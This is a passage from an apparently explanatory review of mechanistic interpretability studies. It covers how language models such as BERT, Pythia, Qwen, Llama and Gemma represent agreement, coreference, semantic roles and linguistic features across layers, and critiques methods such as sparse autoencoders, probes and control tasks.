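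Kennedy applied the layer 16 probe to 18,252 questions such as "What did you see him eat?" and "What did you think he ate?" In a dependency tree, "what" attaches directly to the eating verb in both, so the distance is always 1. In Minimalism, a theory of syntax developed by Noam Chomsky, the second question has more levels of structure between the two words. The probe predicted different distances for different types of question, and Kennedy concludes that BERT's vectors capture this deeper structure. A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to predict a larger distance whenever a clause boundary comes between two words, because words in different clauses are usually far apart in the dependency trees used for training.

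### Tracing agreement with sparse features

To write "The keys to the cabinet are", a model has to match the verb to "keys" rather than "cabinet". In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for the latents responsible for this agreement in Pythia-70M, a six-layer decoder. For every layer, they trained separate sparse autoencoders, with 32,768 latents each, on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.

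They used pairs of sentence openings that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For each latent, they estimated the effect of giving it the value it has in the other sentence:

$$\text{effect}(a) = m(x \mid a = a_{other}) - m(x)$$

Here $x$ is the original text, $a$ is the latent's activation, and $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers one verb form to the other. Calculating this exactly for every latent would take too long, so they estimated it from gradients averaged over ten steps between the two values. They kept the latents with large effects, estimated the connections between them in a similar way, and called the result a sparse feature circuit.

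In two of the four sentence types, a phrase or clause comes between the subject and its verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars" and "The athlete that the managers like". The circuits for these two types had the following stages.

| Position in the text | What the latents respond to or promote |
|---|---|
| The subject | Whether the noun is singular or plural |
| The next word | The start of a prepositional phrase or relative clause |
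| The last word before the verb | Singular or plural verb forms, after attention has moved the number information there |

In the simpler sentences, latents for noun number in the early layers fed directly into latents for verb number in the later ones. The circuits for prepositional phrases and relative clauses shared over 85% of their latents, although the two structures differ. This overlap is some of the best evidence that a dictionary can capture a grammatical process that applies to more than one construction.

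Marks and colleagues tested the circuits by replacing everything outside them with average values. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on the task, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. In the opposite test, removing only a few of a circuit's nodes eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, while it took removing hundreds of neurons to have the same effect.

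These results are incomplete. The circuit that Marks and colleagues annotated in detail, for agreement across a relative clause, had 86 nodes and accounted for only 21% of performance. When measuring performance, the researchers left the first two layers intact because components there tend to respond to specific words and might not carry over to new sentences. The tests therefore don't show that the earliest noun latents are sufficient. Some of the nodes also contain whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, rather than latents, and removing these nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

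The comparison with neurons also depends on which neurons one counts. Marks and colleagues counted each component of the vectors their autoencoders reconstructed as a neuron. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Arora and colleagues showing that circuits of MLP neurons can be as small as circuits of SAE latents. A circuit's small size is therefore weak evidence that the latents are the units the model itself uses. The latents are easier to interpret, though. Human raters gave those most important for agreement an average interpretability score of 62 out of 100, compared with 30 for the neurons. The raters tended to describe latents by topic and overlook grammatical patterns such as "plural nouns", so these descriptions may undercount grammatical latents.

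### Number is easier to trace than subjecthood

The choice of sentence pairs determines what such a study can find. If a latent has the same activation in "The teacher" and "The teachers", swapping its value between them has exactly zero effect. A latent for "this noun is the subject" should behave that way, since the noun is the subject in both sentences. The method would leave it out of the circuit even if the model's verb prediction depended on it.

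For the same reason, the latents that mark the start of a phrase or clause must respond at least slightly to the subject's number, or they would have been left out of the circuits too. The circuits show how number reaches the verb, but they contain little direct evidence about how the model identifies the noun the verb should agree with, which is the part that corresponds to parsing.

Comparing "The lawyer near the doctors" with "The doctors near the lawyer" could reveal a latent for grammatical subjects. Both phrases contain the same singular and plural nouns, but in swapped grammatical positions, so such a latent would be active on "lawyer" in the first and "doctors" in the second. Researchers would still have to rule out latents that respond only to word order.

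### From plural nouns to plural verbs

Solinsky and Pakhomov's results for noun latents in the starting vectors suggest that singular is the default. They also traced number through the rest of Pythia-70M, training their own autoencoders on its attention and MLP outputs and taking most of their test sentences from Marks and colleagues. They changed the values of promising latents directly, rather than relying on gradients alone, and measured the model's preference within 367 pairs of verb forms. They found three routes that information about number takes through the model.

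| Route | Example | Path of the number information |
|---|---|---|
| No attention needed | "The man that the dogs" | The last word is the subject of the next verb, so its own latents affect the verb |
| One step | "The dogs in the park" | From the subject straight to the last word |
| Two steps | "The dogs in the park" | From the subject to the word after it in the third layer, then to the last word in the fifth |

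Plural latents appear in the starting vectors and in the first layer's MLP. The most important latents for choosing a verb form are in the last layer and in the matrix that turns the final vector into word scores. One plural-noun latent in the first layer has a strong effect on a plural-verb latent in the sixth. When Solinsky and Pakhomov set the noun latent to its value from the singular sentence, in sentences with a relative clause, the verb latent moved 75% of the way to its own singular value.

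The two-step route agrees with the stage that Marks and colleagues found on the word after the subject. This is encouraging because the two groups used different autoencoders and different ways of selecting latents, but they studied the same model with many of the same sentences, so it isn't an independent replication. Solinsky and Pakhomov's results for larger models cover only the starting vectors, so the route through the layers is known only for a model with 70 million parameters.

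A latent in the fifth layer shows how a relation can be represented on a single token. In "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for", it is active on every word after "birds". It marks the main subject as plural, which makes it an example of the first form in the table of possible links, but it doesn't indicate which verb the plural applies to. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother", and the latent for the plural "boys" interferes. Removing it from the last word strengthened the model's preference for singular verbs, which are correct here. This is good causal evidence because the removal reduced a specific type of error instead of simply making the model worse.

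*Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, argues that latents count as linguistic evidence only if changing them reliably changes the corresponding behaviour. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a latent that passed this test but had no part in the behaviour. In sentences such as "The man that the dogs see", the next verb has to agree with "man". Increasing the latent's activation on "see" made plural verbs more likely. However, its normal activation followed the grammatical number of "dogs", so the model doesn't use it to choose this verb. A causal test therefore also needs a check that the latent is normally active when the explanation requires it.

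Gradient searches can also miss important latents. For sentences in which the verb's subject is the noun inside the relative clause, a gradient search missed two of the three plural latents in the first layer, though both had strong effects when Solinsky and Pakhomov changed them directly. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate gradient method and found that its estimates mostly matched the true effects, so it is uncertain how many latents their circuits lack. *RelP* (2025) also found sparse circuits for agreement, using a third way of estimating effects.

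### No latent found for the link itself

Solinsky and Pakhomov expected the query and key vectors to contain a latent for the relation between subject and verb. An attention head compares the query of one token with the keys of earlier tokens to determine which to copy from. If the last word's query and the subject's key both contained a "subject of the verb" latent, the head could use that match to locate the subject.

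Solinsky and Pakhomov studied an attention head in the last layer that carried 56% of the effect from the plural-noun latent to the plural-verb latent. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 latents on the head's queries and keys, then removed the latents one at a time from the last word's query. Removal weakened the connection by more than half for 11.04% of the latents, compared with 11.62% of random directions. Because the latents were no more useful than random directions, they abandoned this part of the analysis.

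The model may still have such a direction. A test in which one in nine random changes halves the effect is very insensitive, and a genuine subject latent could be among the 113 or so that passed. But the third form of link, an attention pattern controlled by identifiable latents, hasn't been demonstrated for agreement. It is easier to identify what the head copies. In sentences with a relative clause, a single latent in one head's value vectors, which contain the information to be copied, accounted for more than half of the effect in about 54% of the connections between latents.

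### The same task at different depths

Yao and colleagues studied agreement in Pythia-1B, whose 16 layers are numbered 0 to 15, without using a dictionary. They found a circuit of 18 MLP neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act on the subject in layers 1 to 12, the head in layer 13 copies the subject's number to the last word, and the other eight neurons act on that word in layers 14 and 15.

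On sentences such as "The key to the cabinet", replacing the activations of these 19 components with their averages reduced the model's preference for the correct verb by 78%. Replacing them with their values from the sentence with the opposite number moved the preference 83% of the way towards the other verb form. Results were similar for relative clauses and natural sentences from Wikipedia. Yao and colleagues chose some of the neurons by hand and don't claim to have found the complete mechanism. But the circuit has the same overall structure as the ones in Pythia-70M, and the neurons that act on the subject are also plural detectors, about as active on singular nouns as on words that aren't nouns, so these conclusions don't depend on sparse autoencoders.

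Their most useful result about depth comes from earlier in training. After 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1B already chose the right verb in both sentences of 99% of the pairs, but mainly through two heads in layer 15. By step 18,000, the head in layer 13 had become the most important. Yao and colleagues also applied their analysis to ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410M with different random starting weights. In every version, the set of three leading heads changed between step 2,000 and the end of training. A model can therefore move a grammatical operation to another layer while its behaviour hardly changes, so small differences in depth between two separately trained models are weak evidence of a different processing order.

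The agreement results also show that "early syntax" can mean either that information is available early or that the model uses it early. A noun's number is available from the start, but the model transfers it to the verb's position near the top layer. BERT may not need to transfer it so late, because its input includes the verb along with the subject. A decoder has to predict a verb that hasn't appeared yet, and it can complete the transfer at any layer before the output.

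### Semantic roles without a dictionary

The causal work on semantic roles uses whole attention heads and MLPs. *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) avoids sparse autoencoders because they introduce reconstruction errors and don't guarantee that a latent is necessary for the behaviour. It studies three Pythia models and a Llama model with about a billion parameters, using prompt pairs such as "The courier delivered the package to the", which should continue with a destination ("office"), and "The courier delivered the package with the", which should continue with an instrument ("truck").

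Aljaafari and colleagues describe the circuits in Pythia-1B as highly localised. For the four roles they report in detail (beneficiary, instrument, location and time), the 20 most important components accounted for 90–92% of the measured influence. But each circuit contained only 31 to 36 components after they had selected the 200 strongest connections. If the percentages refer to influence within the circuit, as they appear to, more than half of a circuit's components account for about 90% of its influence, which is much less striking. The circuits are still fairly small, since Pythia-1B has 144 heads and MLPs in total.

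The circuit components differed between semantic roles. The circuit for beneficiaries combined early-layer attention with many late-layer connections, while the circuit for time relied on the middle and late layers by the end of training. This is evidence against locating semantic roles in a single layer, and it is consistent with the wide range of best layers that Griffiths and Musolesi found with probes.

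It is less clear that these circuits are for semantic roles. The two sentences differ only in the preposition, and a model could predict "office" after "delivered the package to the" from word associations, without representing the office as a destination. The study's eight roles also leave out the two most central, the one who acts and the thing acted on. Tenney and colleagues' task included both, so the circuits are a poor test of whether syntax precedes the kind of semantic role that Tenney and colleagues' probes measured.

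### Coreference in attention heads

For pronouns, too, the detailed evidence comes from attention heads. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) studies how Qwen3-1.7B, a 28-layer decoder, continues sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at". The likely next word is "them". If "her bike" replaces "her sister", "her" becomes more likely, because John would probably wave only at Mary. Dang and colleagues created 300 sentence openings of each kind and replaced the outputs of individual heads with their outputs from the other version.

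| Layer | What the head does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Connects a pronoun to the earlier word it refers to, such as "he" to "John" | Attention pattern, plus an effect of around 25% on the pronoun's probability |
| 17 | Attends to "Mary and her sister" as a group | Strongest effect on the information that the heads in layer 23 copy |
| 23 (two heads) | Attend to the people the next pronoun will refer to | Largest effects on the choice of pronoun |

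The head in layer 13 is a clear example of a link that exists as an attention pattern. When Dang and colleagues added "them" to the end of the text, the head connected it to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister". They note that Clark and colleagues had found a similar head in BERT. A dictionary trained on the residual stream could contain latents for what the head copies, such as one for John on the word "he", without any latent for the link.

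Dang and colleagues call the head's role as a map of coreference a hypothesis. They didn't establish that the circuit is specific to coreference. They also didn't examine the MLPs closely, although changing a late MLP strongly affected the pronoun.

Halfway up Qwen, a head links pronouns that are already in the text to their antecedents. In layer 23, the 24th of 28 (86%), other heads perform a different process: they help choose a pronoun that hasn't appeared yet. This second process resembles verb agreement, and it happens at nearly the same relative depth as in Pythia-1B, where the main agreement head is in the 14th of 16 layers (88%). Two models are far too few to establish a pattern, but the similarity suggests that some of these heads are in late layers because they help choose the next word, whether the choice depends on syntax or on reference.

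Results from GPT-2 Small, a decoder with 12 layers, support the same conclusion. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) identified one set of weights that computes the number of a verb's subject and another that computes the number of a pronoun's referent. The two sets hardly overlapped, but they were in the same block of the same layer. The model seems to handle these syntactic and referential tasks separately but at the same depth. Both tasks are about grammatical number, though, which is only a small part of coreference.

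None of this overturns the 2019 result, which concerned the layers at which probes can read linguistic labels from BERT. Studies of attention heads in decoders instead examine where information moves and which word the model predicts next. To test whether sparse autoencoders show the same order of labels across layers, researchers would have to trace dependencies, semantic roles and coreference through one model with one method, ideally in BERT.

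Replacing "Maria" with "Mark" would also change the pronoun from "she" to "he", so the comparison would mainly reveal latents for gender. A better pair is "Maria paid Anna because she had won the bet" and the same sentence with "lost". The names and pronoun stay the same, but "she" refers to Anna in the first sentence and Maria in the second. Some latents would activate differently only because "won" and "lost" have different meanings. Swapping the two names in both sentences would help separate those from latents that encode who "she" refers to.

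## Feature descriptions by layer, from words to discourse

Studies of agreement and coreference follow one relation at a time through a model. The broader claim that sparse autoencoders show the same hierarchy as the BERT probes comes from studies that describe latents from many layers and compare the descriptions. Two such studies from 2025 report an order much like the classical pipeline, from parts of words to phrases to discourse, but in both, the order depends heavily on how the researchers chose and described the latents. Liu and Deng, who worked from the model's weights rather than from text, found instead that early latents are tied to the current word and late latents to the next one.

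### From commas to conversational style

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* examines Llama 3.2 1B, a decoder with 16 layers, and identifies 540 latents that are each specific to one of 15 languages. It then traces the English latents through a sentence that begins "Hamilton has been the primary songwriter, guitarist, and vocalist for Brothers Past".

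| Layers | What the English latents are active on |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Function words such as "has", "the" and "for", and commas |
| 4–8 | Phrases and common word combinations |
| 15 | Almost the whole sentence |

Two English latents in layer 15 distinguish styles, with one most active on conversation and storytelling and the other on formal or factual writing. The researchers report a similar pattern in the other languages, with word parts, function words and punctuation in the early layers, phrases and clauses in the middle, and sentence structure, discourse and conversational flow in the deep layers. They describe this as hierarchical processing.

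The 540 latents are an unusual sample, about one in 4,000. To qualify, a latent had to be active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in its language. A latent for passives or relative clauses would be active far less often, so the search would have missed it at any depth. The dictionaries also cover each layer's MLP output instead of the residual stream, so they describe what the MLP adds at a layer, not everything a probe could read there.

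Even this sample has exceptions to the order. A Thai latent for "Thailand" is in layer 5 and a Portuguese one for "Brazil" is in layer 7, among the layers for phrases. A Turkish latent that also responds to Romance verb endings is in layer 10, although endings are supposed to come early. The researchers say that many early concepts persist in later layers and that they concentrated on what was new at each depth. That is reasonable for a summary, but nobody can tell how strong the trend is without counts of each kind of latent per layer.

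Suppressing a language's latents mainly made the model worse at predicting text in that language, so the latents affect the output. But the researchers changed latents in all layers together, so the result can't show what the latents at any one depth contribute.

### How a description is made

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote the descriptions. For each latent, it received the 40 examples with the highest activations, each with 32 tokens of surrounding text, and described what they had in common. The researchers then gave a language model the description and 100 new examples, half of which activated the latent, and asked it which ones did.

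Accuracy averaged 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. Precision was 0.85 and recall 0.64, so predictions of activity based on the description were usually correct, but they missed more than a third of the cases in which the latent was active. The researchers explain that the descriptions reflect the strongest examples, while the test includes weaker ones.

A description can also miss what a latent's strongest examples have in common. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a latent that is active on "growing" in "growing grim about the mouth". Its automatic label refers to physical action or exertion, which hardly fits. The top examples suggest that the latent is active on verbs that take a body part as one of their arguments. The label names a topic and omits this relation between a verb and its noun, even though the relation is closer to what the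 2019 probes tested. The human raters in Marks and colleagues' study of agreement also tended to prefer topics to grammar.

The larger problem for a claim about order is that free descriptions have no fixed categories. GPT-4.1's description of the conversational latent in layer 15 also lists prepositions, pronouns, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs, and its description of the formal latent lists conjunctions, prepositions and punctuation. Nearly the same items represent the lowest level of the hierarchy in layers 0 to 2. A reader could classify either latent as function words or as style, and someone who expects a hierarchy is likely to choose style for layer 15.

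A fairer test would fix the categories in advance, hide the layer numbers from whoever sorts the latents, and count the results. It would also need to compare them with automatic descriptions of an untrained model.

### Eighteen phenomena in Llama-3.1-8B

In *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models* (February 2025), Jing, Yao and colleagues started from fixed categories, 18 phenomena from a linguistics textbook, and searched for latents that respond to each in Llama-3.1-8B. They number the model's 32 layers from 0 to 31 and list one representative latent per phenomenon. They published a revised version at a conference in November 2025 as *LinguaLens*, which covers morphology, syntax, semantics and pragmatics but not sound.

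| Level | Phenomena | Layers of the chosen latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sibilants, vowels, stress | 7, 7, 9 |
| Word form | Past tense, suffixes for people who do something, plural nouns | 8, 12, 12 |
| Syntax | Intransitive verbs, transitive verbs, linking verbs, genitives, inversion | 17, 17, 18, 20, 21 |
| Meaning | Causality, contrast, progression, metaphor, simile | 22, 24, 25, 26, 26 |
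| Use in context | Discourse markers, politeness | 27, 31 |

The apparent hierarchy in the table, which is much neater than any found by a probing study, depends partly on which latents Jing and colleagues chose. They picked good examples of each phenomenon, not the earliest or strongest latents in the model, and they report that other layers have their own latents for the same phenomena. Layer 26, for instance, has four closely related to politeness. If the table had used one of those, politeness would have come before discourse markers and level with simile.

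Information can also become available before the layer where its latent is found. The chosen past-tense latent is in layer 8, but Li and Subramani's probes could recover inflection at nearly every depth of the decoders they tested, including the one that contains this latent.

To find the latents, Jing and colleagues compared sentences that contain a phenomenon with two kinds of control. One kind removes it and leaves everything else alone, even if the result is ungrammatical, as in "The book on the shelf are all about history" for plural nouns. The other stays grammatical. If a latent is active on a share $p_1$ of the sentences with the phenomenon and a share $p_0$ of the controls, two scores follow:

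$$PN = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}, \qquad PS = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

$PN$ is high if the latent is rarely active without the phenomenon, and $PS$ is high if adding the phenomenon usually activates it. A latent active on 90% of the sentences and 10% of the controls would score 0.89 on both. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, averaged over both kinds of control where both exist. This score was above 0.92 for every phenomenon except metaphor, which scored 0.82.

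These scores are probably too high, because Jing and colleagues selected the latents on the same sentences they used to score them. They chose from about 260,000 latents per layer, using only about 160 sentences per phenomenon. The controls also don't rule out simpler explanations. In the contrast test, one control deletes "but" from "I wanted to go out, but it was raining", and the other replaces the second clause with one that begins with "then". A latent for "but" and similar words would pass both controls without representing any relation between the clauses. The study also required the latent to work in both Chinese and English, which rules out a latent for a single English word but not one for words that mean "but" in either language.

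Jing and colleagues also tried to follow latents through the model by applying one layer's autoencoder to the vectors of other layers. Most of the phenomena they plotted activated their latent over a wide range of layers. Those that didn't activate it in the early layers were mostly semantic, and those that didn't in the late layers were mainly syntactic. This seems to support the hierarchy, but the choice of latents could produce the same pattern. An autoencoder should work less well on vectors from distant layers, since directions can change between layers. The semantic latents come from layers 22 to 26, furthest from the early layers, and the syntactic ones come from layers 17 to 21, further from the late layers.

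### A pronoun between layers 6 and 15

One example in the study involves coreference. In a sentence with several possible referents for a pronoun, the pronoun activated the latents for its referent, an apple, at layer 15 but not at layer 6. The two words are thus linked by shared latents, which suggests that information about the referent has reached the pronoun by the middle of Llama.

This is only one illustration at two layers, so it can't locate coreference precisely. But it shows how misleading it would be to read the table of layers as a processing order, since that would mean Llama works out what a pronoun refers to at layer 15 but doesn't recognise a transitive verb until layer 17.

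### Changing the latents

To test whether the latents affect the output, Jing and colleagues set five of them to 10 or 0 while the model generated text, then asked GPT-4o whether the corresponding phenomenon had become more or less prominent. The table shows how often the phenomenon changed in the intended direction, with results for random latents in brackets. Each rate for a chosen latent comes from 50 trials.

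| Latent (layer) | Set to 10: more prominent | Set to 0: less prominent |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense (8) | 12% (4%) | 48% (44%) |
| Linking verbs (18) | 52% (24%) | 48% (40%) |
| Causality (22) | 32% (20%) | 40% (36%) |
| Simile (26) | 72% (52%) | 48% (52%) |
| Politeness (31) | 60% (32%) | 44% (20%) |

Jing and colleagues conclude that all five latents clearly have a causal effect. The figures support this for politeness, and for linking verbs and similes when the latent is raised. For past tense and causality, removing the latent makes a difference of 4 points, or two texts out of 50. Raising the past-tense latent produced more past-tense verbs, but also incoherent text. Jing and colleagues suggest that removal has little effect because other latents compensate. This is plausible, but changing up to four related latents in layer 26 made little difference.

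None of this tests the order from words to discourse. To test it, researchers would have to change latents for the same phenomenon at several depths and find the layers where the change has the largest effect.

### Reading latents from the weights

Liu and Deng criticise descriptions based on top-activating text because they leave out what changes in the model when a latent is suppressed. Their alternative needs no text. A latent has an encoder direction $e$, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction $d$, which it adds to the residual stream. For each word $t$ in the vocabulary, they compute

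$$\text{input score} = e \cdot E_t, \qquad \text{output score} = d \cdot U_t$$

where $E_t$ is the word's starting vector and $U_t$ is the vector the model uses to score it as the next word. (They rescale $d$ first, as the model would.) A high input score means that the word tends to activate the latent, and a high output score means that the latent makes the word more likely to come next.

They count a latent as semantic if its ten highest-scoring words are similar in spelling and have similar vectors, and if its scores concentrate on a few words. The label "semantic" overstates what these criteria capture, since a latent for "http", "HTTP" and "https" fits them well. The criteria are also unrelated to semantic roles.

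In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of semantic latents falls with depth when measured by input scores and rises to over 50% when measured by output scores. That figure depends on the score thresholds. Liu and Deng used the median values for layer 20, about two thirds of the way up, which gives an average share of 21% over all layers. The strictest thresholds they tried gave an average of 7% and the loosest 33%. The shape of the curve hardly changed, so the rise towards the output is a much more reliable finding than any particular percentage.

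Ablation shows the same trend. When Liu and Deng removed latents flagged by their output measure, the associated word's score typically changed by 1.2 at layer 16 and 4.6 at layer 30, compared with about 0.1 for similar unflagged latents.

Around layer 11, both shares are below 1%, so the method provides almost no information about the layers where one might expect grammar and coreference. Liu and Deng found another role for latents there. They measured how strongly each latent's direction affects the queries and keys of the next layer's attention heads, and found the largest effects in the middle layers. Removing a latent they had identified as specialised for attention disturbed the relevant head far more than removing a comparable latent. Such latents may help move information between words without resembling any particular word, which would make them hard to describe from word lists or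 top examples.

### Shared and separate embeddings

Both measures give a U-shaped curve in Gemma-2 because the model uses the same vectors to read words and to score them as outputs, so $E_t = U_t$. Llama-3.1-8B uses separate sets of vectors. In Gemma's autoencoders, a latent's encoder direction $e$ and decoder direction $d$ are also closely aligned. Together, these two facts mean that the latent's input and output scores must be nearly the same.

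In this invented example, vectors have only two numbers. The model with shared embeddings represents "ice" as (1, 0) for both input and output. The one with separate embeddings uses (1, 0) for the input and (0, 1) for the output.

| Latent (invented) | Shared: input score, output score | Separate: input score, output score |
|---|---|---|
| Early, active on the word "ice" | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Late, makes "ice" likelier | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

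With shared embeddings, both measures count both latents, so each curve is high at both ends, while with separate embeddings each measure counts only one of the latents. Gemma and Llama may therefore go through the same two stages even though their curves look very different. Liu and Deng suggest that separate embeddings also change how the autoencoder distributes its latents. That may be true, but the overlap between the two measures is enough to explain the basic shapes of the curves.

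In the comparison with BERT, two dictionary studies can therefore find opposite trends in "semantic" latents without disagreeing about what the models do.

### A stage that the pipeline has no label for

All eight of the 2019 edge-probing tasks are about words already in the text, not the word the model will produce, so the probes could not have found a stage that prepares the output. If layers 20 to 24 of a model only prepared the output, adding them would not change a cumulative probe's score. Their differential scores would be zero, and the expected layer for every task would be the same as if the model had ended at layer 19.

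Separate probes for each layer can hint at whether the top layers replace some information about the current word. If they do, probe scores for that information may fall, as they did for word identity in Li and Subramani's decoders, but the drop doesn't show what replaced it.

The limitation is in the labels, not in probing itself, since a researcher could train a probe to predict the next word as easily as a semantic role. Voita and colleagues had already measured information about the next word by layer in 2019, and Aoyama and Schneider later used BERT's own output step to read predictions from its layers. The stage would also look different in BERT. The 2019 probes ran with every word visible, and BERT's usual output for a visible word is that same word, so preparing the output would mean recovering the word's identity. Voita and colleagues saw this recovery in the top two layers of their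 fill-in-the-blank model.

The multilingual study offers more evidence of an output stage in decoders. Latents shared by nine or more languages are concentrated in the early and middle layers, while those specific to one language are mostly in the middle and late layers. Deeper language-specific latents also promote words from their own language, whereas shallower ones promote generic or mixed vocabulary. The researchers see this as support for the view that a model converts its input into a language-independent form and later converts it back.

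The style latents at the top of Llama 3.2 1B could belong to the same stage. Layer 15 is the last layer before the output, so a latent active on conversation would help there by making "yeah" or "uh" more likely as the next word. Someone describing the latent from the text it is active on would label it discourse, while someone working from its weights might label it word prediction. Computing which words the two style latents promote would be an easy way to compare these explanations.

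### Removing latents for single words

Latents that respond to one word are the simplest case for studying how a latent's role changes with depth. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million latents from six models for ones that are active on a single vocabulary item and its variants. In GPT-2 Small, 91% of them were in layer 0, where, as Cho and colleagues explain, attention has not yet brought in context. In the Gemma models, they were spread over layers 0 to 4. Results from sparse autoencoders and probes therefore agree, almost inevitably, that word identity dominates in the lowest layers.

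For the causal tests, Cho and colleagues instead selected latents by how closely their decoder directions match a word's starting vector. They removed each latent wherever it was active and measured the change in the model's score for that word. The score fell significantly more than it did when they removed comparable latents in 178 of 208 layers, counting each combination of model and dictionary separately.

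Removing a latent does more direct damage to the output in later layers. In Gemma-2-2B, with the Gemma Scope dictionaries, removal lowered the word's score by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Early latents can still matter, because the test measures how likely the word is to come next, while an early latent for "Paris" mainly indicates that the current word is "Paris", which rarely follows itself. Later layers can also repair early damage, as Elazar and colleagues found when they deleted part of speech from BERT.

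Early removals instead disrupt the layers that follow. Their total effect on later layers was about 7 times that of late removals with Gemma Scope, and 16 times with BatchTopK, another set of dictionaries for the same model. Cho and colleagues conclude that early latents support later processing while late ones shape the output directly, which fits Liu and Deng's two stages. But some of the difference is probably due simply to the number of layers left to affect. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so a latent in the first quarter has seven to nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter. If the total is a sum over those layers, early latents cause no more disruption per layer than late ones with Gemma Scope, though they still cause more with BatchTopK.

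Cho and colleagues also report that latents from Llama Scope, the public collection for Llama-3.1-8B, are largely redundant. After a removal, the word's rank among the possible outputs at that layer stayed within twice its previous value 98% of the time, compared with 62–71% for the Gemma-2 models with Gemma Scope. They attribute this mainly to how researchers trained the dictionaries. But they tested Llama Scope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model with the same dimensions, so the model could also be the cause. Llama's separate input and output embeddings are a likely reason. Cho and colleagues selected latents by their match to input vectors but measured the effect of removal by output scores. Gemma-2 uses the same vectors for input and output, but in Llama a latent can match a word's input vector closely without having much effect on its output score.

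Comparing two dictionaries trained on the same model avoids this problem. In Gemma-3-1B, removing single-word latents had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers with Gemma Scope and in 18 of 25 with BatchTopK. The choice of dictionary therefore partly determines which layers seem to depend on these latents.

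## Random labels and untrained networks as a check on both methods

The choice of dictionary or probe can change which layers of a model seem to matter. Researchers can check such results by giving a probe random labels, to see how much it learns by memorising, or by applying a method to a network with random weights, which has no learned structure to find. Many probes do badly on these checks. Sparse autoencoders train without labels and so avoid some of the faults of probes, but their usual quality scores hardly distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. Matching their latents to linguistic labels also brings back most of the faults of probes.

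### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the random-label check later used by Li and Subramani and by Bondielli and colleagues. Hewitt and Liang call the random-label version of a task a control task. A probe can learn a control task only by memorising each word's label, so high selectivity (much higher accuracy on real labels than on random ones) suggests that the probe isn't just memorising.

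In this invented example, the test text has 100 words, and 90 of them also occur in the training text.

| Probe (invented) | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 96 | 88 | 8 |
| Small | 95 | 60 | 35 |

Neither probe can do much better than 90 on the random labels, because both have to guess the label of any new word. The large probe nearly reaches that limit, so most of its 96 on the real tags could come from memorising words. The small probe can't memorise as many words, so it must rely more on something that words with the same tag have in common.

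Hewitt and Liang found the same contrast when they probed the first layer of ELMo for part of speech.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

They also trained probes to find each word's grammatical head. In the control version, each word form always attaches to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 on the real task and 93.0 on the control.

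The edge probes of Tenney and colleagues were also nonlinear, so memorisation may partly explain their high scores. It is less of a problem for the order of tasks they found across layers, because a probe can already memorise word forms at layer 0, and the expected layer is calculated only from gains above the layer 0 score.

Layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe for part of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to access there.

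But selectivity is also biased, because it will rise if word identity fades with depth, even if part of speech is no easier to read. Between the two layers, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on the real labels and by 6.0 on the random labels, so the whole rise in selectivity comes from the drop in accuracy on the random labels.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that a control task is too unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best possible model just memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. This small gap made it look like the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests indicated the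 opposite.

Control tasks can target shortcuts other than memorising words. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could succeed just by recognising a vector's position in a chain of reasoning, so one of the paper's controls gives all vectors at the same position the same random label. A similar control for edge probing could give the same random label to all pairs of words that are equally far apart. This would show how easily a probe can exploit distance, which Slobodkin and colleagues found to affect the expected layer.

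### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is to predict labels from vectors with a probe. Suppose two people have the vectors for a text, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If a probe they share gives the correct label a probability of 1/2, sending that label takes one bit, and if the probability is 1/8, it takes three.

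The receiver doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so the two build one as they go. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without any compression. Both people train the same probe on those labels and use it to compress the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until all the labels have arrived. The total length is

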